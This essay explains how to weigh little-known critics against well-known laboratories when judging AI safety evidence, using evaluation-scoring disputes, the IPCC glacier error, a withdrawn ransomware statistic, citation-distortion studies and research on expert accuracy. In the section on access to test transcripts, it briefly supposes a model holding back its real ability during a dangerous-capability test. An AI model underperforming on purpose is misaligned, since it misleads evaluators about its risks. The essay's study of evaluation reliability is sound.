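# How to weigh lesser-known experts against well-known sources when judging AI safety evidence

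## The decision an assessor faces

AI safety evidence bears on whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether the measures against that harm work. It includes test results, arguments, incident records, surveys and forecasts. An assessor is the person or team who uses this evidence to state how confident they are in a claim, such as that a given model could not help a novice build a biological weapon. The sources differ widely in reputation (how well known and well regarded they are), and assessors have to decide how much that difference should count.

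In a common kind of case, a well-known laboratory tests its new model and reports that the model cannot guide an untrained person through the bench work needed to make a biological weapon. A few weeks later, an analyst with hardly any citations posts an argument that the laboratory scored the test wrongly. According to the analyst, the laboratory counted every question the model declined to answer as a failure, and the model beat the specialists on the questions it did answer. The assessor cannot rerun the test, and must put a number on how much the laboratory's report should raise confidence that the model lacks this capability and how much the analyst's argument should then lower it.

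Scoring leaves a lot of room for judgement. SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models know about biology, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For one set of tasks it published the results twice, with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. On its test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's older model Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but still outscored GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Refusals were also hard to classify, because GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution. Graders make mistakes too. The experts who re-marked physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had to separate the model's real errors from defective questions and from correct answers that an automatic grader had rejected, often because the model had written them in an equivalent form. If a grader wrongly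 rejects correct answers in a test for weapons knowledge, the model looks safer than it is.

The case also has a close precedent. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, disputed the grounds on which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had judged various models to be below their danger thresholds. By Stein-Perlman's account, OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI had not explained why these results were compatible with safety. Google DeepMind had first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the same model's score with several attempts per task and got about 0.72.

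Some months later, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that four developers now said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This is consistent with the earlier complaint but doesn't prove it, because the newer models may simply have been more capable.

### Who has to settle such disputes

People who write scientific assessments face this problem on the largest scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on advanced AI for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its readers face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The writers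 of such a report have to decide, sentence by sentence, whether to include a disputed test result and how to qualify it.

Reviewers of safety cases face a narrower version of this decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer outside the developer has to judge whether the evidence supports that argument. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, did this kind of work in spring 2026 in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

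Risk modellers need the assessor's answer as an input. They lay out the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how severe each path is. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that a capability score is an input to such a model, not a measure of risk in itself, because the harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and what defences are in place. An error in the score therefore affects every later step. The same group suggests that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

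Officials often have the least time and the most topics to cover. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic or systemic risks. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that lawmakers largely left the methods open. The code of practice under the EU law calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are. The rules therefore give an official reading a developer's assessment little help in deciding whose criticism of it to take seriously.

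### Where the evidence appears

Much of the most important evidence first appears in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI, for example, published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on its own site. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, and the document often leaves out details that an outsider would need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several such documents with a published reporting standard and found all of them weak on examples of the test material and on detailed lists of the elicitation conditions, which are the tools, prompts and number of attempts testers used to try to bring out the model's full ability.

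A system card also contains both measurements, such as "The model scored 60%", and judgements based on a measurement and a threshold, such as "The model is safe enough to release". Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the judgements are harder to check. They give the example of a summary stating that outside testers found no added weapons risk above a threshold, and write that developers almost never publish the testing protocol or the reason for choosing that threshold.

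Outside evaluators report on models they did not build. Some get access before release. SecureBio, for example, had about a week with GPT-5.5, with the developer's biological content filters switched off. Others test models as they come out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in December 2026. Gray Swan has a good reason to keep its test questions private, which is to keep them out of training data, but this means critics cannot inspect them.

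Preprints are papers that researchers post online before peer review, or without ever seeking it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) analyzed public comments sent to regulators and found that 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%, were to preprints. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share should rise as recent ones go through review. Preprints are also common in research on safety cases. Of the 112 studies gathered for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), 36% were journal articles, 31% preprints and 28% conference papers.

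Forum and blog posts have no editor, but criticism of a system card often appears there first. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti (2024), writing in a personal capacity, questioned what OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests of its o1-preview model had established. The following year Righetti co-wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the reporting standard just mentioned. An assessor who filtered out forum posts in 2024 would have missed Righetti's criticism but read the later paper on the same subject.

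Surveys and forecasts express people's opinions as figures. Surveys record what a group believes now, while forecasts give a probability or a number for something not yet known. Bengio and colleagues included forecasts of AI capabilities that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Incident records document some past harms, but Jackson and colleagues warn that reporting is selective and that entries seldom show how much the AI contributed to the harm. Expert judgement fills the gaps left by tests and incident records, but it is slow to collect, open to bias, and dependent on those same tests and incidents.

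### Why a name is tempting, and risky

No assessor can read everything published on AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at the conferences it covers, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports that the number of computer science preprints grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while the number of formal publications doubled. Using familiar names to choose what to read takes little effort. It may also be reasonable, since a famous laboratory employs capable people and has a good deal to lose from a public mistake. Going further and adopting a source's view because of who holds it, without judging the reasons, is usually called deference.

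In an older science, other institutions would have tested a well-known source's reputation before an assessor had to weigh it. Journals would have refereed the papers, rival groups would have repeated the experiments, and forecasts made decades ago would have proved right or wrong. AI safety is too young for most of this to have happened. If a researcher predicted in 2024 what AI would do by 2030, we can't yet tell whether the prediction was right, however often colleagues cite it. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence about future systems consists largely of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

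A source's reputation is an especially poor reason to accept a claim that a model lacks a capability. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. That limit applies equally to tests by well-known and lesser-known laboratories.

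The assessor also has to consider each party's interests. A developer that reports "no dangerous capability" may avoid stronger safeguards or a delay. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers also have incentives to keep important information proprietary, so the party with the most at stake often controls what others can check. Outside evaluators are not fully free of this control. METR worked on the Anthropic review under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could at that time have vetoed publication. METR disclosed the arrangement, reported that Anthropic had made no redactions, and said it wanted to narrow such powers in future. Little-known critics have interests as well, since finding fault with a famous laboratory is a quick way to be noticed. A motive on either side is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but it does not determine whether the argument is correct.

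### What "well known" runs together

People who call a source "well known" may mean any of six things, and the six come apart in practice.

Fame is how many people recognise the name. Citations are how often other papers refer to the work, which may be because it is right, came early or supplied a useful dataset, or in order to refute it. Institution is the employer or affiliation printed under the name, and it can make a source look stronger or weaker than it is. For example, Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appears in it as "Independent", and so does Tegan McCaslin, the lead author of the STREAM standard.

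Subject knowledge means knowing the particular question in dispute, which is narrower than the field. METR, among the most prominent evaluators of AI systems, stated in its review of Anthropic's report that it lacked the relevant expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A track record, in the strict sense, is scored performance on past questions whose answers are now known. Few sources in AI safety have one, whether or not they are famous. The last of the six is access to unpublished information. In the opening case, the laboratory has the transcripts of every test run, while the analyst has a table of averages.

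Whether the laboratory's access or fame matters depends on what the dispute is about. If the analyst says that the laboratory's published figures do not add up to its published score, anyone can check that, and neither access nor fame helps the laboratory much. If the analyst instead suspects that the model held back its real ability during the test, the transcripts are close to decisive. The laboratory's access to them is then a real reason to listen to it, provided that someone there has read them with that question in mind. An assessor who notes only that the laboratory is better known has not yet considered which kind of dispute this is.

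### Confidence in a claim and trust in a source

Four ideas from probability make it possible to state confidence precisely enough for someone else to disagree with it.

- **Probability** is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a claim is: 0.75 for rain tomorrow means that rain is three times as likely as no rain.
- **Odds** express the same thing as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false: 0.75 becomes 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1.
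- A **likelihood ratio** measures the strength of a piece of evidence, as the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false: if a scanner beeps at 90% of bags that contain a knife and at 10% of bags that do not, a beep has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a knife.
- **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true: a well-calibrated forecaster who says "70%" on a hundred occasions is right on about seventy of them.

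A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, and one below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence gives the assessor no reason to become more or less confident in the claim, however impressive it sounds.

Vague answer scales hide differences that numerical estimates would show. Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. On the question METR thought most important, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 40%. METR also doubted that the staff were calibrated, because its earlier trials had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

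Confidence in a claim is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true. Trust in a source is a judgment about how careful and candid the source is, and how often it would make such a claim if the claim were false. Trust affects confidence through the likelihood ratio. If a laboratory would announce "no dangerous capability" about equally often whether or not the capability was there, the ratio is near 1, and the announcement should barely change the assessor's confidence. An assessor can reach this conclusion while still thinking highly of the laboratory's staff.

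METR's review shows that an assessor can judge a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Its agreement rested substantially on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science.

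## Tracing a claim to its source and counting independent sources

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting its argument because METR had run tests of its own. Most sources that repeat a claim have run none. Before deciding how far to trust each source, an assessor therefore has to find out which ones hold any evidence, and how many of those hold different evidence. The work goes in this order:

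1. Write down the claim exactly, with its unit, its period and the group it covers. "Gangs that use AI carried out 80% of attacks" and "AI powered 80% of attacks" are different claims.
2. Open the document cited for the claim, then the document cited there, and continue until you reach data, an argument, or a document that has neither.
3. At each step, note what changed: a dropped "may", a wider scope, a different year.
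4. Look for data that point the other way and that nobody in the chain cites.
5. Group together the sources that share data, authors, funders or assumptions, and count the groups.

### The glacier date

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, published a report with a mistaken paragraph about Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC wrote that the likelihood of the glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. In the next sentence, it wrote that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The paragraph cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF.

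Banerjee and Collins traced the IPCC's sentences to their sources in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (2010). The glacier areas came from a 1996 paper by V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. In April 1999, the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* misquoted that year as 2035 in an article on the Himalaya. The same article credited the disappearance date to a study by an international commission on snow and ice, then quoted the glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain as if Hasnain were a separate source. Hasnain was the study's only credited author, and the study was never published and contained nothing like the quotation.

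The Independent recounted that the journalist Fred Pearce read the Indian article, contacted Hasnain and wrote a version for *New Scientist*, which WWF then repeated. Hasnain later told Pearce that the claim was "speculative". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?*, Hasnain denied having put forward such a date at all. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in either case, no measurement or model had produced the 2035 date.

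The WWF report contained the date, so an assessor who looked up only that report might have stopped there. But the IPCC had apparently copied from the magazine *Down to Earth*, which had divided one glacier's retreat of 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121, giving 135 metres a year instead of 23. The IPCC's table repeated this error, while WWF's table had the correct rate. Banerjee and Collins could only guess why the WWF report was cited. Perhaps an author looked for another reference after a reviewer complained that the section had only one.

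Several people objected before publication. David Saltz, a reviewer from a desert research institute, pointed out that glaciers cannot disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors replied that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text as it was. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University referred them to papers suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. They answered that they could not get the papers, though other IPCC authors cited at least one. Japan's government questioned the probability, and the authors added "likely", a term from the IPCC's scale for stating confidence, to one sentence. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author of the IPCC's volume on physical science, says he warned the organisation in 2006.

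MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reported that the error survived until late 2009, when the geographer Graham Cogley looked up the sources. Even Cogley's published correction left out the Indian magazine. Saltz's objection had required only a careful reading of two adjacent sentences, with no knowledge of glaciers. Anyone who looked up one more number could have found that Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres, a fifteenth of the area in the report.

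In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It found that unpublished and unreviewed sources were often relevant and appropriate, so it recommended strengthening and enforcing the existing procedure for using them rather than banning them. It said the IPCC should tell authors how to evaluate such sources, specify which types are unacceptable, and flag the rest in the text. This approach suits AI safety better than a ban would, because much of the evidence in that field first appears in preprints, system cards and forum posts.

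### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to groups using AI. No journal had reviewed their working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for measuring cyber risk.

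Others soon repeated the figure. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". The figure also appeared in Dataconomy's *MIT Sloan* (2025) and TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. All four relied on one source, the working paper. The claim had also grown stronger. The working paper counted attacks by groups that its authors believed used AI, which leaves open whether AI played any part in a particular attack. Its subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, had already blurred this difference.

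The paper's tables suggest where the percentage came from. The paper labels eight groups "AI-enabled" and adds up their attacks, from LockBit's 815 to Funksec's 74, to get 2,272. It then divides this by a total of 2,811 recorded incidents. But 2,811 is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by ten groups in a later table. Those ten are the same eight plus Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199). The 80.83% therefore appears to be eight groups' share of ten groups' attacks, excluding all other ransomware. The later table's heading describes all ten groups as associated with AI, so the same method applied to all ten would have given 100%.

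The evidence that the eight groups used AI was also thin. For four of them, which accounted for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the footnotes lead to advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, none of those advisories mention AI. The footnote for Akira, which accounted for another 314 attacks, leads to a page warning that AI-driven attacks would come in 2025. The security company Check Point did describe Funksec as powered by AI, but Funksec was the smallest of the eight. A longer table of groups said to use AI cites a Microsoft blog post and a list on GitHub.

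The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it was untrue that almost all the major ones used AI. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods. MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported. Siegel said that a revised version was on the way, and that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", which is a much weaker claim than the one in the subtitle. MIT Sloan also removed all mention of the paper from its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and said so in an editor's note.

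The critics' claims also need to be traced to their sources. Gooding, TechRadar and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* all relied on Beaumont, and TechRadar took its story from another outlet, The Register. Gooding wrote on a security vendor's blog. The criticism is convincing mainly because anyone can open the advisories and add up the tables. Beaumont's statement that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident is weaker evidence, because a victim may be unable to tell that AI wrote the email that let the attackers in. Gooding notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency did find criminals using AI for phishing and voice cloning. The share of ransomware attacks in 2024 that involved AI is therefore unknown, and the withdrawal is not evidence about the share in 2026.

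### When a whole literature repeats a claim

An assessor can trace a single date or percentage in an afternoon, but tracing a claim through hundreds of papers takes a more systematic method, like the one the neurologist Steven Greenberg developed. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers on the claim indexed in PubMed, with 675 citations between them. He recorded which papers had their own data and whether each citation supported or criticised the claim. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

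Of the ten papers with relevant data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the other six reported on 35 patients examined by independent laboratories. These laboratories found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers' data. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, so other authors were evidently neglecting papers because of their results rather than who wrote them.

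Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four review articles from a single research group, none containing new data, lay on 95% of these paths. The claim also changed as papers cited one another. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it to support the unqualified statement that they come first. Another team found no sign of the protein's precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this result as confirmation.

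To test how much the selective citing mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who made the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. He ran no experiments on muscle, so his study examines how the belief spread but doesn't settle whether it is true. It also covers only one claim, though others have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" in research on a type of lung surgery, where a paper questioning the operation was cited only twice.

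A claim can spread this way and still be roughly right. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's method to 3,693 documents on two familiar figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that had no data or did not contain the figure. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares from the available data, they got 18–50% for grain and 45–90% for water. Both figures fall inside those ranges, though four-fifths of the grain simulations came out below 40%. An assessor who finds no support at the end of a citation chain should therefore return to what they would have believed without the claim, rather than conclude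 that the claim is false.

### Ten sources that count as fewer than two

Some sources that have their own evidence will still overlap. Shared authors are the easiest overlap to spot. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on pools and childhood asthma, found that five of the six most-cited researchers worked in the same group. Shared assumptions are harder to see. Two teams may use separate data to estimate the risk from an AI model, but if both assume that a high score on a written biology test means the model can help a novice do lab work, both will be wrong if that assumption fails.

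A short formula shows how much overlap costs. Suppose *n* sources estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate, with errors that vary around zero. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If one estimate has error variance *v*, the average of all *n* has variance

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

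The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Each source's error can be split into a part that all ten share and a part of its own, each with half the variance. Averaging the ten sources reduces the variance of the separate part from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the shared 0.5 unchanged. The average therefore has 0.55 of the variance of a single source, and 1/0.55 is about 1.8.

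| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between sources' errors is *r*, the effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, adding an eleventh source like the other ten raises the effective number by about 0.015. Adding an equally accurate source whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1, if the assessor weights it properly. This is a strong reason to read a little-known analyst who has collected new data before reading another famous commentator on the old data.

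Overlap has an even larger effect on odds. If each source alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, ten independent sources that agree multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. With a correlation of 0.5 and errors that follow a bell curve, ten agreeing sources multiply the odds by about 7.

Nobody knows *r* exactly. Estimating it takes a record of past errors, which few sources in AI safety have. The assessor can instead try a low and a high guess. Ten sources are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones if *r* is 0.2, and about 1.6 if it is 0.6. If the conclusion holds at both values, the assessor doesn't need a more exact estimate.

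### Agreement among people who read each other

Errors also become correlated when people take account of each other's conclusions. In an information cascade, people go along with the prevailing view even when their own information points the other way, because they assume others had good reasons for it. This can happen even if everyone reasons correctly.

Suppose a hundred researchers check a claim that is as likely to be true as false, each with a method that gives the right answer two times in three. They publish their verdicts one after another, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the work behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own result. The first two researchers both get "true" and publish it. The third gets "false" but publishes "true", because the two earlier verdicts outweigh one result. The fourth knows that the third would have published "true"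 whatever the result, so the fourth, like everyone afterwards, still has only the first two verdicts to weigh against their own result, and also publishes "true" either way.

A hundred unanimous verdicts therefore rest on two checks. Each check has a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they give odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is true, which leaves a 20% chance that it is false. The third researcher's contrary result is never published.

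Greenberg thought the amyloid literature might be a cascade of this kind. In theory, one person who publishes solid contrary evidence can end a cascade. He doubted that this holds in medicine, where contradicted claims often persist and authors gain from joining the cascade. He obtained nine grant proposals on the subject that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained selective or distorted citations. AI safety researchers read the same forums and forecasts, so if twenty of them give similar dates for a future capability, an assessor should ask how many worked out a date before seeing anyone else's.

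Experts may also agree because each has checked the matter and found the same thing. The *r* in the formula is the correlation between their errors, and people can agree closely without sharing any errors. If ten mathematicians each work through a proof and find it valid, their agreement is strong evidence, because they are unlikely to have all made a mistake at the same step. The three laboratories that found little or no amyloid in muscle had examined different patients, so one laboratory's bad sample could not have misled the other two. Greenberg acknowledged that many beliefs that spread by repetition rest on sound data.

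The assessor can tell the two kinds of agreement apart only by asking what each expert did. An expert who collected new data could have discovered that the old data were wrong. One who reanalysed the old data could have caught a mistake in the calculation but not a flaw in the measurements, and one who only read the conclusion could have caught neither. In the opening case of the laboratory and the analyst, an outside evaluator could settle whether refusals had counted as failures by rescoring the laboratory's transcripts, but would have to test the model again to find out whether the original test had brought out its full ability.

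## What a source's reputation predicts

Once an assessor knows which sources hold separate evidence, ranking them by reputation makes sense only if well-regarded sources are right more often than obscure ones. It is also risky, because a familiar name may change how the assessor reads an argument. Studies, mostly outside AI, have found that reputation is a weak guide to who is right but can sway readers a great deal.

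### Esteem among colleagues

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and conservation. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, from near-novices to people with forty years of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated everyone in their workshop, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the topic. The researchers measured peer esteem as the average rating a person received from the others.

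Everyone then answered 5 to 10 questions in private, giving a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess and a confidence level for each. They saw the whole group's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again in private. The organisers took the questions from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases so that they could check the answers.

In every workshop, participants gave higher esteem ratings to colleagues with more years in the field, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. People's ratings of themselves also closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, even in groups where most people were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction.

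The ratings were much less useful for predicting who would be right. The table shows the correlation between esteem and error, which is the average distance between a person's best guesses and the truth. A negative correlation means the better-regarded people were more accurate.

| Workshop | People counted | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
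| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that peer status cannot identify the accurate experts, so organisers have to test them. That conclusion goes a little further than the data, because nine of the twelve correlations favour the better-regarded people and the groups were too small to detect a modest link. With 20 people, a correlation needs a size of about 0.44 to reach significance, and the risk analysts' second-round correlation only just missed that.

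The average correlation between esteem and error across the six groups, weighted by group size, is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after. If esteem and error both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.19 means that the better-regarded of two randomly chosen participants is more accurate about 56% of the time. Given the margin of error, the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to about 62%. Esteem was a weak guide to accuracy in these workshops, but the results don't show that it was useless.

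The small number of questions probably hid part of the link, because luck strongly affects a score based on five or ten answers. But the groups included novices, which should have made the link easier to see than it would be among established experts.

Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. Among the frog ecologists, several of the most experienced people improved greatly once the group had clarified the questions, which is why that correlation changed so much. The group's average answer after discussion was usually at least as good as the answer its best-regarded member had given beforehand. This comparison favors the groups, since the best-regarded members had not yet heard the discussion. Even so, the best-regarded risk analyst was slightly more accurate than the group.

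### Fame, rank and citations

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a more public kind of reputation by collecting about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists on questions such as whether inflation would rise. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, according to Dan Gardner and Tetlock's summary in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011).

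According to CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), fame was the one consistent difference between the forecasters, and the more famous they were, the worse they did. In a passage Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock makes the narrower claim that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities that are too extreme, but may still pick the right outcome as often as anyone else.

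Gardner and Tetlock attribute the difference between better and worse forecasters to style of thinking. The better ones, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many sources and often said "however". The worse ones, the hedgehogs, applied one big idea everywhere and were more likely to call things certain or impossible. In *Expert political judgment*, Tetlock (2006) reports that people who weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). He suspected that overconfident experts attract the media because they are quotable and that they also seek the attention, which would make fame partly a sign of a confident style.

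Qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish the two groups either. Gardner and Tetlock described the predictive value of doctorates, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes as "disconcertingly close to zero".

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested academic standing in more detail. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, they asked 208 academics to forecast how much effort online workers would put into a simple task under 15 different conditions, including cash payments, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. The forecasters first saw the results of three other conditions to give them a sense of the scale. The experiment had nearly 10,000 participants, enough to measure the average effort in each condition precisely.

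DellaVigna and Pope then checked several kinds of standing against accuracy:

- **Rank:** associate and full professors made larger errors than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics.
- **Citations:** the least-cited third of the academics was the most accurate third, although the link was no longer significant once the analysis also included rank and field.
- **Topic:** academics who had published on the idea behind a particular condition forecast it no better than the rest, and the data rule out a benefit larger than about 5% of the average error.
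- **Setting:** academics who had run studies on the same online platform did no better than those who had not.

Eminent academics did not appear to rush the survey, so haste is an unlikely explanation. The academics had expected their highly cited colleagues to do better.

A trial question worked better than any of these credentials, but only modestly. Academics whose error on one simple condition was 100 points smaller had errors about 9 points smaller on the other conditions, compared with an average error of 169 points. Among students and online workers, the gain was about 30 points. Averaging people's forecasts helped far more. The average of five academics' forecasts was typically off by 114 points, and the average of all 208 was off by 93, which beat 96% of the individuals.

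A larger data set gives similar results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some people forecast well across many studies. In the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*, Mark Burgman describes the same pattern in a US intelligence forecasting programme. Across five research groups, experience, publications and status did not predict who would judge well, but past performance on similar questions did.

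One large study conflicts with DellaVigna and Pope's findings. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. UCLA Anderson Review reports that teams that had published on a topic forecast it more accurately, but that teams' confidence in their own expertise did not predict accuracy. The different tasks may explain the conflict. A researcher who has published on polarisation probably knows how fast the usual measures change from month to month, while one who has published on charitable giving may not know how hard a particular group of online workers will try. An assessor should therefore ask whether someone's publications gave them knowledge that the question at hand requires.

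Citation counts may be a poor guide to which published findings are sound, as well as to who forecasts well. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy looked at papers in psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other teams had tried to repeat. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations on average than the papers that held up. A handful of very famous failures can shift an average like this, so it would be a mistake to treat a high citation count as a warning sign. But the result gives no support to treating it as a mark of reliability, or to weighting the members of an expert panel by their citations.

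### Where expertise pays

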